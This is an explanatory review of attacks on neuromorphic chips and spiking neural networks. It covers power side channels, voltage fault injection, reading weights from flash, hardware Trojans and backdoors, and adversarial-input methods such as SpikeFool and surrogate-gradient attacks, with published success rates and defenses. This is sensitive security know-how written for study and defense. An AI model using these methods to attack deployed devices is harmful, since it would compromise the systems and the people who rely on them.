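# Physical attacks on neuromorphic chips, and whether adversarial attacks on simulated spiking networks carry over to them

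## How neuromorphic chips compute and what an attacker can reach

Neuromorphic chips are processors modeled on the nervous system. Their units exchange brief all-or-nothing pulses, called spikes, and usually compute only when a spike arrives, so a chip monitoring an empty corridor computes little and draws little power. The networks they run are called spiking neural networks (SNNs). Carver Mead, an engineering professor at the California Institute of Technology, pioneered the field in the 1980s with analog circuits that imitated neurons and synapses, according to *Spike-based neuromorphic computing*, by Gebregiorgis, Yousefzadeh and colleagues. Companies now market neuromorphic chips for wearables, industrial sensors, drones and defense equipment.

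An attacker can fool an SNN, like other neural networks, with an adversarial example: an input altered slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. An attacker with physical access to the chip has more options, such as measuring its power use, disturbing its supply voltage, reading its memory or changing the circuit before delivery. Researchers have tried most of these attacks only on simulated networks. A real chip rounds its weights, may drop or reorder spikes, and in some designs computes with noisy analog parts, so an attack that works in simulation may not work on the chip.

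### Spikes and thresholds

A biological neuron rests at about −70 millivolts. Incoming signals push the voltage up, and if it passes roughly −55 millivolts the cell fires a pulse that peaks near +40. Otherwise the voltage drifts back to rest. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron keeps this much of the biology and drops the rest. Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems*, a survey of security research on these systems, describe it as a widely used model in deep spiking networks. For a machine that moves in discrete time steps, the update is

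V[t+1] = βV[t] + Σ w_i s_i[t]

V is the neuron's potential. The leak factor β lies between 0 and 1 and fixes how much of the potential survives from one step to the next. The term s_i[t] equals 1 if input i spiked at step t and 0 if it did not, and w_i is the weight of that connection, which can be negative. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike of its own and V goes back to zero. (Some designs subtract the threshold instead and keep the remainder.)

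Take a neuron with β = 0.8, a threshold of 1 and two inputs, A with weight 0.6 and B with weight 0.3. Its membrane potential starts at zero. A spikes first, then B, then A again.

| Step | Incoming spike | New potential | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 = 0.60 | none |
| 2 | B | 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.3 = 0.78 | none |
| 3 | A | 0.8 × 0.78 + 0.6 = 1.224 | spike, then reset to 0 |

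If an attacker deletes B's one spike, the potential ends the third step at 0.984, just short of the threshold, and the neuron doesn't fire. An attacker can also prevent it from firing without changing the input, either by raising the threshold to 1.25 or by reducing A's stored weight from 0.6 to 0.4, which lowers the final potential to 0.896. The same arithmetic applies in working networks, but their neurons often have hundreds of inputs, so a single spike seldom matters this much.

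A classification network typically has one output neuron, or a small group of them, for each class, and it picks the class with the most spikes over a time window. Other coding schemes put the information in the exact timing of spikes or in the joint activity of a population. An attacker who shifts a spike by one time step can corrupt a timing code but doesn't change the count of input spikes. Even count-based networks are somewhat sensitive to spike timing, though, because a neuron's potential leaks away between spikes.

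### Digital chips and analog crossbars

Digital event-driven chips hold each weight as a number in ordinary memory. A spike travels between cores as a small packet of data. The receiving core looks up the matching weights, adds them to the potentials of its neurons and checks them against their thresholds. Intel's Loihi and Loihi 2, IBM's TrueNorth, SpiNNaker, SynSense's Speck and BrainChip's Akida all work broadly like this, though their details differ considerably. SpiNNaker 2 is a mesh of small ARM processor cores, so much of the neuron computation runs in software.

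Speck puts a spiking processor on the same piece of silicon as an event camera, a sensor whose pixels each report changes in brightness as they happen. neural-loop's *Speck*, a community data page, lists 328,000 neurons, 8-bit weights and a power draw of about 5 milliwatts for the chip. The Akida chip now in production, the AKD1500, has 32 processing units, each with 100 kilobytes of memory for weights and neuron potentials, according to BrainChip's *AKD1500 Neuromorphic Processor System Hardware Data Sheet* (2026). Its inner layers pass on values of only 1, 2 or 4 bits. Such coarse rounding is one reason a chip's output may differ from that of the simulation used to compute an attack.

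In an analog design the weight is a physical property of a component. The usual layout is a crossbar, a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a small device at each crossing. Each device has a conductance G, which says how easily current flows through it. The chip applies voltages V_i to the rows, and the current that leaves column j is

I_j = Σ G_ij V_i

The current through each device is its conductance times the voltage across it (Ohm's law), and the currents that meet on the same column wire add up (Kirchhoff's current law). Suppose three devices on one column have conductances of 50, 20 and 10 microsiemens, and the chip applies 0.2 volts to the first and third rows and nothing to the second. The column carries 0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 12 microamperes. That current is the weighted sum Σ w_i s_i from the neuron equation, and the chip computes it in one step without fetching any weight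 from memory. Conductance can't be negative, so designers commonly use two devices for each signed weight and subtract one current from the other.

The devices are often memristive, meaning that they store a value as electrical resistance, as resistive RAM (RRAM) does. Many memristive devices keep their state without power, so someone who steals an unplugged chip also gets the weights stored on it. Memristive devices also differ from one another, drift over time and switch somewhat at random. Sorrentino and colleagues point out that these properties affect both attacks and defenses. For example, noise may make a finely tuned adversarial input less effective, but it can also hide the effects of a malicious circuit.

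Crossbars are used for both conventional and spiking neural networks. Much of the security research on crossbars concerns conventional networks, and its findings only partly apply to spiking chips because the inputs and surrounding circuits differ.

### What is on sale in 2026

Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker 2 are still mainly research machines. Sandia Labs' *Advancing neuromorphic computing at the Neural Exploration and Research Lab* describes large systems of both at Sandia, a US national laboratory. Sandia's Hala Point machine has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and 1.15 billion artificial neurons in a case the size of a microwave oven. TrueNorth also came out of corporate research rather than a product line. To attack one of these machines, an outsider would normally need an account on it or a way into the building.

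Akida is different because anyone can buy it. BrainChip (2026) announced on June 30 that several customers had begun receiving production quantities of the AKD1500 for defense and wearable uses. A company release from November 2025 named Parsons, Bascom Hunter and Onsor Technologies among the firms involved in BrainChip's medical and defense work with the chip. BrainChip's *AKD1500 Edge AI Co-Processor PCIe Commercial Temp 5 Pack* costs $199.99, or about $40 a chip.

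The Dutch company Innatera opened a developer program on November 5 and sells evaluation hardware for its Pulsar chip through the distributor DigiKey (Innatera, 2026). According to Peddie (2026), in *Innatera opens Pulsar to sensor developers*, distribution has begun in Europe and is due to reach other markets by the end of the year. Pulsar combines spiking networks with an accelerator for conventional image networks and a small general-purpose processor. IEEE Spectrum gives the chip's size as 2.8 by 2.6 millimeters. A product built on such a chip also runs ordinary software, which an attacker may well find easier to break than the spiking part.

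SynSense released Speck in 2022 and priced a demonstration kit at $199, according to a notice on Design & Reuse. The company has since moved toward medicine. 凤凰网's *甬企携类脑芯片竞逐新赛道* (2026), a Chinese news report from September, covers the debut of a SynSense chip that records and processes neural signals, and mentions an earlier chip that the company had tested on epilepsy detection. Memristive crossbars are further from commercial sale. TetraMem (2026), a Silicon Valley company, announced in October the tape-out of a new analog RRAM processor, meaning that the finished design had gone to the factory.

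The makers publish little about protection against attackers. BrainChip's *AKD1500 M.2 Development Card Product Brief* (2026) lists "secure application personalization", and the company's shop page advertises "secure on-chip adaptation, no cloud". Both phrases refer to the chip's ability to learn on the device, so that a user's data need not travel to a server. This helps privacy but does nothing against an attacker who holds the device. The August 2026 data sheet for the PCIe version of the chip describes no secure boot (a check that only approved code or data loads at start-up), no encryption of weights and no tamper protection. The silicon may still have some of these protections. It has fuse-related pins that BrainChip tells customers not to connect but doesn't explain further, and a customer can add protection in the surrounding system.

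Sorrentino and colleagues reviewed research published between January 2014 and June 2026 and named no attack on a deployed neuromorphic product. Their survey covers scientific papers, so it would not include an incident that a company handled privately. There were also few deployed products to attack until 2026.

### From camera to decision

Suppose a doorbell uses an event camera and a neuromorphic chip to decide whether a person is approaching. The earliest place an attacker can interfere is the light that reaches the camera. An attacker in view can change that light by wearing a chosen pattern, moving in an unusual way or holding up an object. This is easy, but the attacker can't place individual spikes, because the camera determines how changes in the scene become spikes.

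When a pixel in the sensor sees a large enough change in brightness, it sends out an event with its position, the time, and whether the light rose or fell. An attacker can shine a flickering lamp or a laser into the lens to produce events that no ordinary scene would.

The events then travel to the processor. On Speck this path lies inside the chip. In a doorbell with a separate camera, it runs over a cable and perhaps through a host processor's software, and whoever controls that path can add, delete or shift single events. Most simulated attacks assume this degree of control. Speck can also accept events from outside the chip. According to the documentation of Sinabs, a software library for the chip, developers can bypass the built-in camera and use the processor directly. Researchers need this input to replay recorded data. To exploit it in a finished product, an attacker would first have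 to take over whatever supplies its data.

The processor combines incoming spikes with the model's weights. BrainChip sells the AKD1500 as a co-processor, and a host loads the weights over a standard interface, either PCIe or SPI. The weights may sit in a separate flash memory chip on the same board. An attacker who opens the case can try to copy the model by reading that memory or recording the traffic as the weights load. Anyone who can write to the memory can also change the model, and the change lasts until the owner reloads a clean copy.

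An attacker can also exploit learning on the chip. If the doorbell adapts to its surroundings, its inputs change its weights, so a visitor who repeatedly gave it misleading inputs could in principle teach it something wrong. Sorrentino and colleagues discuss work by Nazari and colleagues that analyzes this kind of poisoning, along with faults and power leaks, during on-chip learning.

The AKD1500's core runs at a nominal 0.8 volts, with a permitted range of 0.76 to 0.84, and typically draws 1.25 amperes. Because a neuromorphic chip computes when spikes arrive, the current it draws tends to follow the network's activity. An attacker can measure this current and use it as a side channel, an unintended signal that reveals what a device is computing, to try to infer what the network is doing or how it was designed. An attacker can also inject faults by briefly pushing the voltage outside its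 permitted range to try to make a neuron misfire or a bit change. An attacker who controls only the input may still be able to run down the doorbell's battery by choosing inputs that trigger far more spikes than usual.

An attack can also begin before the device is in use, while the chip is being designed or manufactured or the network is being trained. Chip companies normally have another company do the manufacturing, as BrainChip does with GlobalFoundries for the AKD1500. A dishonest party at the design or manufacturing stage could add a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the circuit. A dishonest supplier of the trained network could hide a backdoor in it, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The doorbell's buyer would struggle to notice either, because the device works normally until the trigger appears.

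### Knowledge and access

Papers on attacks differ widely in what they assume the attacker knows and can do, and their results can only be understood in light of those assumptions. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. Sorrentino and colleagues also use "gray-box" for an attacker with partial knowledge, such as one who knows the hardware specifications but not the model's parameters.

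Attackers also differ in their access to the device. A remote attacker never handles it, but may send it data over a network, stand in front of its camera or pick up its emissions from a distance. A hands-on attacker ("local" in the survey) interacts with the hardware, for example by opening the case, attaching a probe or replacing a memory chip. Either kind of access can come with any level of knowledge. A researcher may have full white-box knowledge of a network but no way to reach the device, while a thief with the doorbell on a workbench may at first know nothing about the model.

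An attacker with physical access can also read the weights out of flash memory, which turns a black-box attack into a white-box one. The attacker can then take as long as needed to compute adversarial inputs and use them remotely against other units with the same model. Low chip prices also help with side-channel attacks, some of which need a reference device on which the attacker first learns how power use relates to computation. At $40 a chip, a hobbyist can afford the reference device, though the measuring equipment costs more.

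Sorrentino and colleagues also distinguish passive attackers, who only observe, from active ones, who cause faults and study the response. They separate power attacks that need just one recording, or trace, from those that need statistics over many. An attack that needs thousands of traces with chosen inputs is a serious threat to a stolen device but much less of one to a doorbell mounted on a wall.

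### Four levels of evidence

How much we can learn about a real device from an experiment depends on the experiment's setting. Sorrentino and colleagues classify studies by validation method, and a slightly simpler four-level scheme covers most of the literature.

| Level | What is real | What the experimenter still assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software or circuit simulation | The network's arithmetic, or a model of the circuit | Chip behavior, device variation, measurement noise |
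| FPGA measurement | Electrical signals from working logic | That a manufactured neuromorphic chip behaves alike |
| Fabricated chip | Rounding, event handling and device flaws of that chip | Often the input, which may come from a file |
| Physical scene | Light, distance, movement and the camera | Often the processor, which may be an ordinary computer |

An FPGA is a programmable chip on which engineers can run and measure a circuit design before or instead of manufacturing it. Its power traces are real measurements, but it uses energy in programmable wiring that a purpose-built chip doesn't have. The strength of a leak on an FPGA is therefore only a rough guide to its strength on a purpose-built chip.

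The levels can't be strictly ranked. A test with a real lamp and a real event camera may send its events to a network on a graphics card, and a test on a real neuromorphic chip may use events that a program edited one at a time. Each test includes real hardware that the other lacks. For attacks on the input, the most convincing experiment would alter a physical scene, capture it with a real event camera, and feed the events to a fabricated chip that makes the decision.

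### How the 2026 survey judges the evidence

Sorrentino and colleagues call the field early-stage and conclude that most side-channel and fault attacks on SNNs and in-memory hardware "remain simulation-based or conceptual". They see a gap in carrying these attacks over to Loihi, TrueNorth or memristor crossbars. They consider leakage through power use the best-supported physical threat, mainly because of measurements on FPGAs and conventional accelerators. The evidence for fault injection and hardware Trojans is weaker. Adversarial inputs are the most studied attack, but nearly all of that work uses software networks and a limited set of standard datasets.

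The survey's summary tables support this. Of the eight representative attacks on hardware they list, five rely on simulation alone, one relies on an algorithmic evaluation, one includes an FPGA test and one includes a prototype chip. The survey lists eleven more attacks on spiking networks, including adversarial, backdoor and privacy attacks. One has power measurements from an FPGA and another has what the survey calls a hardware-oriented evaluation, but none has a measurement on a fabricated neuromorphic chip. The tables are selective and omit some experiments on fabricated chips, so these counts slightly understate how much testing has been done on such chips.

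By contrast, nine of the survey's eleven examples of defensive circuits use measurements from physical devices. These circuits use the random variation of memory devices to generate secret keys or random numbers. Physical measurements are probably more common here because groups that invent a new memory device already have one to measure, whereas groups that study adversarial inputs mostly have graphics cards and public datasets.

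Sorrentino and colleagues add that the field has no standard benchmark suite and no widely adopted threat models. This makes numbers from different papers hard to compare. An attack success rate, for instance, is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal, but some researchers count every test input and others count only those the network classified correctly before the attack. If a network classifies 80 of 100 inputs correctly and an attack flips 60 of those, the success rate is 60% of all 100 inputs or 75% of the 80.

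## Adversarial inputs computed on simulated spiking networks

Most attacks on simulated SNNs are white-box. The attack program works out which small changes to the input would most alter the network's output, makes those changes and runs the network again. To find those changes, it needs a gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each input value. Spiking neurons don't have a useful gradient, so researchers substitute something else, and much of the disagreement about how easy SNNs are to fool comes from differences in what they substitute.

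### A gradient for the spike

A neuron outputs 0 when its potential is below the threshold and 1 when it is at or above it. The slope of this step function is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, multiplies slopes together from the network's output back to its input, so a single zero slope makes the product zero. Applied to an SNN without modification, it returns zero for almost every input event, so the attacker can't use the gradient to choose which events to change.

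Researchers therefore replace the slope of the step with a smooth function, the surrogate gradient. The neuron still fires all-or-nothing when the network runs forward, and only the backward calculation uses the substitute. One common choice, the arctangent surrogate, is

1 / (1 + π²(V − θ)²)

where V is the potential and θ the threshold. It equals 1 at the threshold and falls off on both sides. Many developers already train SNNs this way, so an attacker can reuse their software.

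The three-step neuron from the previous section shows how the calculation runs through time. With a leak factor of 0.8 and a threshold of 1, it reached a potential of 1.224 after spikes from A, B and A. The last A spike contributed its full weight of 0.6. B's spike came one step earlier and contributed 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the first A spike contributed 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.384. The arctangent surrogate at 1.224 is about 0.67. Multiplying each contribution by this value gives gradients of roughly 0.40 for the last A spike, 0.16 for B's spike and 0.26 for the first A spike, so an attacker who wants to silence the neuron would delete the last A spike first.

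If the attacker instead uses a rectangular surrogate, with a constant slope within 0.2 of the threshold and zero slope outside that range, all three gradients are zero because the potential is 0.224 above the threshold. The neuron is as easy to silence as before, but the attacker can no longer use the gradients to find an input change that silences it.

### From slopes to events

Attack software typically cuts an event recording into short time bins and writes 1 where a pixel reported an event and 0 where it did not, with separate entries for brightening and darkening. An attacker can only flip these entries, whereas in an image they can make every pixel slightly brighter or darker. Researchers therefore measure the size of an attack on event data by L0, the number of flipped entries.

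Gradients are real numbers, so an attack has to convert them into flips of binary input entries. Rounding after every step loses small updates before they can add up. In *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision*, Büchel, Lenz and colleagues (2021) tried updating a continuous copy of the input and rounding it only to run the network. This fooled the network on 49% of samples from N-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits recorded with an event camera. A variant that treats each entry as a probability and samples from it reached 100%, but changed a median of 839 events.

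### SpikeFool

The main contribution of Büchel and colleagues is SpikeFool, which needs far fewer changes to the input. They adapted it from SparseFool, an attack on ordinary image classifiers.

1. Treat the network as if it were linear around the current input and compute the shortest move to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. Real boundaries curve, so the program repeats this until the class changes.
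2. Hand the result to a linear solver, which looks for a way across the boundary that changes few entries. A parameter λ sets how hard it tries: values near 1 give the fewest changes but fail slightly more often.
3. Never take a step smaller than a minimum size η. Close to the boundary the computed step becomes tiny, and a tiny step may not push any neuron over its threshold, so the output spike counts stay the same and the search stalls.
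4. Round the altered input to whole numbers of events.
5. Keep each entry between a lower and an upper bound, here 0 and 1.

Without the minimum step, the attack succeeded on only 12.9% of 100 N-MNIST samples. Büchel and colleagues compared the finished algorithm with two earlier attacks, which they reimplemented, following published code where it existed. The success rates count only samples that the network classified correctly before the attack.

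| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Median L0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N-MNIST | SpikeFool (η = 0.2, λ = 2) | 99.53% | 256 |
| N-MNIST | Liang and colleagues | 100% | 865 |
| N-MNIST | Marchisio and colleagues | 74.41% | about 32,300 |
| IBM Gestures | SpikeFool (η = 0.1, λ = 2) | 99.87% | 200 |
| IBM Gestures | SpikeFool (η = 0.1, λ = 1) | 97.61% | 116 |
| IBM Gestures | Liang and colleagues | 99.77% | 1,346 |
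| IBM Gestures | Marchisio and colleagues | 92.44% | 227,343 |

IBM Gestures contains recordings of eleven classes of hand and arm movement. Each sample here lasted 200 milliseconds and was divided into 20 bins, with 655,360 entries in total, of which the Marchisio attack flipped about a third. Büchel and colleagues attributed this to missing bounds and rounding. The Liang attack was more competitive. It used up to eleven times as many events as SpikeFool but ran faster, taking about half a second per gesture sample. SpikeFool took around 2.5 seconds per 200-millisecond sample, which is far too slow to alter a live stream.

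SpikeFool adds events far more often than it removes them. In one N-MNIST run, it added an average of 214 events per sample and removed 7.6. It put most of the added events near the beginning of the recording, probably because these networks used neurons without a leak. In such neurons, an early event's effect on the membrane potential doesn't decay, so it can help cause a spike at any later point in the recording. This pattern should be weaker with leaky neurons.

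The networks were small and only moderately accurate, at about 85% on N-MNIST and 84% on gestures. SpikeFool did less well when a Peking University group reran it for *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) on a gesture network with 95% accuracy. It succeeded on 69 of 100 samples, with a median of 1,908 changes. The group's own attack succeeded on all 100, with a median of 770. It uses the gradient only to pick candidate entries, then flips each one and runs the network to measure the effect. Once it has fooled the network, it removes the unnecessary flips. The counts aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the group divided each recording into ten frames. But SpikeFool's success rate of near 100% with 200 events was measured on one small network and doesn't hold for SNNs in general.

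### One perturbation for many inputs

SpikeFool computes a new perturbation for every recording, so the attacker has to know the input in advance. A universal perturbation avoids this. Büchel and colleagues computed one for each gesture class, in the form of a patch of extra events meant to make the network classify any gesture as that class. They optimized each patch over many training recordings and moved it within the area of the gesture. In simulation, the patches produced the intended class in 77% of cases on average, ranging from 50% for a clockwise left-hand movement to 99% for a right-hand wave. Random patches of the same size also produced "right hand wave" 81% of the time, so the network's bias toward that class accounts for much of the 99%. For four other classes, random patches never produced the intended class.

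Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2025) use a simpler method in *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks*. They run every recording in the dataset through the network, compute how the classification loss depends on the potentials of the first layer, and add up these gradients across all recordings. Places and times with a large total matter for many inputs. They then convert the totals to probabilities and round them to 0 or 1, which gives a single pattern of events to add to any recording. The pattern caused errors on 87.7% of gesture recordings and 78.4% of recordings of spoken digits. The digits come from the Spiking Heidelberg Digits dataset, which uses a model of the inner ear to convert sound to spikes. They suggest that an attacker could turn the pattern back into sound and play it near a microphone, but they did not try this.

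Raptis and Stratigopoulos present their 87.7% as an improvement on the 77% of Büchel and colleagues, but the two attacks have different goals. The earlier patches had to produce one chosen class, while the newer pattern only has to produce some wrong class, which is easier. The newer figure may also be too high, because they computed the pattern from the dataset and then tested it on 1,304 of the 1,341 gesture recordings, most of which had probably been used to compute it.

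Raptis and Stratigopoulos's second attack computes a separate perturbation for each input. It learns a flip probability for every entry and balances three aims: few changes, fewer spikes from the originally winning output neuron, and a clear margin for the new winner. It succeeded on every recording the network had classified correctly, and on gestures it changed 0.0018% of entries. That percentage depends on how finely the software divides time, so event counts give a better comparison with SpikeFool. With one-millisecond steps over 1.45 seconds, a gesture recording has about 47.5 million entries, so 0.0018% is roughly 855 events. This is about 118 per 200 milliseconds, close to SpikeFool's smallest median. On N-MNIST the attack changed about 212 events on average, against SpikeFool's median of 256. The universal pattern for gestures contains about 37,500 events, some 44 times as many as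 an attack on one known recording.

An attacker who alters a recording divided into time bins also assumes that the target will bin it the same way, but a developer can set the bin length to trade accuracy against delay and energy. Du, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Raw Event-Based Adversarial Attacks for Spiking Neural Networks with Configurable Latencies*, alter the raw event stream instead. While computing the attack, they treat events as continuous values and switch randomly between latency settings so that the result doesn't depend on any one setting. Extra terms in the objective keep the changes sparse and the stream realistic. They report higher success rates than earlier methods across latencies on four event datasets. This brings the simulation a little closer to a real device, which receives events rather than prepared frames.

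### Are spiking networks harder to fool?

Several researchers have argued that SNNs resist adversarial inputs better than conventional networks do, and there are plausible reasons why they might. A small change in the input often shifts a neuron's membrane potential without pushing it across the threshold, so the change doesn't reach the next layer. The potential leaks over time, which erases old disturbances. Some SNNs also encode images as random spike trains, which adds noise that an attacker can't predict.

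Spyrou, Stratigopoulos and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for this view in *On the Trustworthiness of Spiking Neural Networks and Neuromorphic Systems*. They trained conventional and spiking versions of a convolutional network on each of three image sets: handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then used two standard attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every pixel once in the direction that increases the network's error, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind. The spiking version kept higher accuracy on all three sets, and the gap was widest on CIFAR-10.

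Both attacks follow the gradient, but an SNN's gradient is a substitute, called a surrogate. If the surrogate is bad, the attack fails and the network looks robust. Specialists call this gradient masking, and many published defenses for conventional networks have failed because of it. In *Attacking the Spike*, Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) measured its effect on SNNs by attacking the same networks with seven surrogates, changing only the backward calculation. For one spiking network on CIFAR-10, with a maximum change of 0.031 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the attack success rate was 17.4% with the fast sigmoid surrogate and 94.6% with the arctangent.

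No single surrogate was best everywhere. The piecewise exponential did very badly on that CIFAR-10 network, at 19.6%, but was the strongest choice on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. An evaluator also can't assume that the surrogate used in training is the best one for an attack. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* reports a test on CIFAR-10 in which FGSM had a success rate of 52% with the training surrogate and 80% with a surrogate as wide as the spread of potentials in the network. A thief who copies weights from a chip's memory won't find the training surrogate there, because the chip doesn't need it to run the network, but can attack more effectively with a different one.

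In *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2023), Bu, Ding and colleagues replaced the usual step-by-step gradient with one computed from average firing rates, using a smooth curve to relate a neuron's input to its rate. They had first shuffled the order of each neuron's output spikes in several trained networks and found that accuracy hardly changed. It fell from 93.1% to 92.2% in one network and from 77.0% to 75.4% in one trained on event-camera data, so these networks evidently carry most of their information in spike counts. On one CIFAR-10 network, the rate-based gradient raised the success rate of FGSM from 84% to 93%. It could add little to the stronger PGD attack, which already succeeded more than 99% of the time with the usual gradient. On the event-camera data, the improvement was negligible (59.51% to 59.56%).

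Bu and colleagues also repeated the comparison between spiking and conventional networks, training six SNNs with different leak factors and a conventional network with coarsely rounded values, all with the same architecture. The SNNs did sometimes better and sometimes worse than the conventional network under the usual surrogate attack, but all six were easier to fool under the rate-based attack. Random encoding was the exception in their wider results. A network with randomly encoded inputs resisted PGD in about 43% of cases, while its counterpart without random encoding resisted almost none. The randomly encoded network was less accurate on clean images, at 87% against 93%.

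An attack can fail because of how it estimates the gradient, even when the network is vulnerable. In the Peking University group's tests on a spiking transformer for ImageNet, PGD succeeded 2.8% of the time with the rate-based gradient and 100% of the time with the group's own surrogate gradient, at the same attack strength.

Some evaluators now try many surrogates and count an input as robust only if the attacks using them all fail. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) reports 26.5% accuracy for one network under the rate-based attack but 19.7% under such an ensemble. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) also uses ensembles and adds a gradient-free attack. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues analyzed mathematically how far gradients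 vanish under different surrogates and designed one with adaptive sharpness. It raised attack success rates across architectures, neuron models and training schemes, and they conclude that the robustness of current SNNs "has been significantly overestimated".

A weak gradient can reflect real robustness. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) links the resistance of one family of SNNs to the many zeros in its input gradients, and cites theoretical work in which the density of those gradients limits how vulnerable a network can be. A zero gradient is correct if the output doesn't depend on that input. But it can also come from a surrogate that misses a real dependence, as with the narrow rectangle above, and telling the two apart takes stronger attacks. Spyrou and colleagues describe no test with other surrogates, so their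 result doesn't show which explanation is right. The head-to-head comparison by Bu and colleagues is better evidence, and the SNNs did worse in it.

### When the attacker has a different model

All of this assumes the attacker has the deployed network. Without it, the attacker can compute an adversarial input on another network and hope it transfers. Xu and colleagues tested transfer between pairs of networks, drawn from a set of twelve, on CIFAR-10. They used images that both networks in a pair classified correctly and recorded the best of four attacks.

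| Network used to compute the attack | Network attacked | Misclassified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional ResNet | Spiking ResNet converted from a conventional one | 99.1% |
| Conventional VGG-16 | Spiking VGG-16 converted from a conventional one | 98.1% |
| Conventional VGG-16 | Spiking VGG-16 trained directly | 65.4% |
| Spiking ResNet trained directly | Spiking VGG-16 trained directly | 19.3% |
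| Spiking VGG-16 trained directly | Spiking ResNet trained directly | 15.3% |
| Large vision transformer | Spiking ResNet trained directly | 8.1% |

How easily an adversarial input transfers to a spiking neural network (SNN) depends heavily on how developers made the network. Many train a conventional network and then convert its weights, because this is easier than training with spikes. The converted network inherits the weaknesses of the original design, so an attacker may need only a similar conventional network to compute the input. Two SNNs trained directly with spikes share far fewer weaknesses if their architectures differ.

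Bu and colleagues got higher success rates for black-box attacks, often around 90% for PGD on CIFAR-10, with an attacker who had only basic information about the model. On event-camera frames, their FGSM attack worked 48% of the time as a black-box attack and 60% with full access. An attacker who is unsure what the target runs can also compute one input against several models at once. Xu and colleagues built such an attack, which adjusts the weight of each model and the choice of surrogate as it runs. It did much better on mixed pairs of spiking and conventional networks than attacks on a single model. Keeping the architecture secret therefore gives a directly trained network some protection, but a converted one very little.

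### Training against attacks

The standard defense is adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs in the network's training. Büchel and colleagues used a version called TRADES, which adds a penalty when the network's output for an attacked recording differs from its output for the original. They made the attacked recordings with a quick five-step PGD attack and tested the trained networks with SpikeFool.

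| Weight of the penalty | Accuracy on clean gestures | SpikeFool success | Median L0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 79.2% | 98.2% | 438 |
| 0.01 | 81.4% | 98.8% | 511 |
| 0.05 | 75.3% | 97.7% | 1,434 |
| 0.1 | 73.2% | 95.5% | 1,316 |

SpikeFool still succeeded against the defense more than 95% of the time, but it needed about three times as many events. Whether this helps the defender depends on the attacker. One who controls the data path can add 1,400 events as easily as 400, unless the device checks for unusual activity. The defense also lowers accuracy by four to six percentage points at its two stronger settings.

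Xu and colleagues tested four kinds of adversarial training on image SNNs, and how well the defenses appeared to work again depended on the choice of surrogate. Against HIRE, a method designed for SNNs, attacks on CIFAR-100 succeeded 26% of the time with the worst surrogate and 96% with the best. The strongest defense, training on many artificially generated images, limited attacks with the best surrogate to a 56% success rate on CIFAR-10, but the defended network classified only 67% of clean images correctly.

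### A detector that keeps reporting objects

Nearly all of these experiments concern classifiers, which give one answer per input. Object detectors draw boxes around the objects they find, and an attack on one usually makes the boxes disappear, which a monitoring program can detect. *Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, April 2026) described a different failure in EMS-YOLO, a spiking detector. Under a ten-step PGD attack, EMS-YOLO kept 71% of its detections, but almost all of them were wrong, and its mean average precision, a standard accuracy score between 0 and 1, fell from 0.528 to 0.042. A related conventional detector, YOLOv3-tiny, lost 99.6% of its detections under the same attack.

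Kang and Baek saw this only in EMS-YOLO, one of the four spiking architectures they tested. The other three mostly lost their detections, as conventional detectors do. EMS-YOLO was also the only one to meet their three conditions for running on a neuromorphic chip: binary spikes, additions in place of multiplications, and no dense matrix operations. They suggest that the two findings may be related but accept that a single model can't show it. They used ordinary photographs and did not run the detector on a chip.

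The result also depends on the strength of the attack. The attack's objective was to lower the detector's confidence everywhere, so a detector that keeps 71% of its boxes has partly withstood it. A stronger version with 100 adaptive steps removed 89% of the detections and left precision about as low, at 0.056. This difference looks like the familiar problem of an attack with poor gradients. Kang and Baek reject this explanation, partly because inputs computed on other models had almost no effect on EMS-YOLO. When gradients are masked, such inputs often work better than a direct attack. But low transfer between differently built SNNs is common, as the CIFAR-10 results show, which weakens this argument. Testing EMS-YOLO with a full set of surrogates would be more informative. For now, the practical lesson is only that a monitor that just counts detections can miss an attack on at least one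 spiking detector.

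## Why a chip answers differently from its simulation

An attack program usually stops as soon as the predicted class changes, so the altered input ends up just across the decision boundary. A chip's arithmetic differs slightly from the simulation's, which can be enough to put the input back in its original class. Most clean inputs lie further from the boundary, so a network may lose almost no accuracy when moved to a chip, even though some attacks computed in simulation no longer work there.

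Some errors recur every time the chip processes the same input. An attacker who has the chip, or a good description of it, can build these errors into the simulation. Other errors vary randomly from run to run, so an attacker can learn only how large they tend to be.

| Mismatch | Type of chip | Same on every run? | Effect on a small adversarial change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rounded weights | Digital, some analog | Yes | Shifts each neuron's potential slightly |
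| Time bins in the simulation | Digital event-driven | Yes, if the event order is the same | Creates or removes spikes |
| Reordered events | Digital event-driven | Not always | Creates or removes spikes |
| Dropped events | Digital event-driven | Depends on the load | Removes part of the attack or of the original input |
| Programming error and device variation | Analog | Yes, until someone reprograms the chip | Changes every weight, differently on each chip |
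| Stuck cells | Analog | Yes | Changes a few weights a lot |
| Drift | Analog | Changes over hours and days | Makes an old attack less accurate |
| Read and output noise | Analog | No | Lets the same input succeed once and fail the next time |

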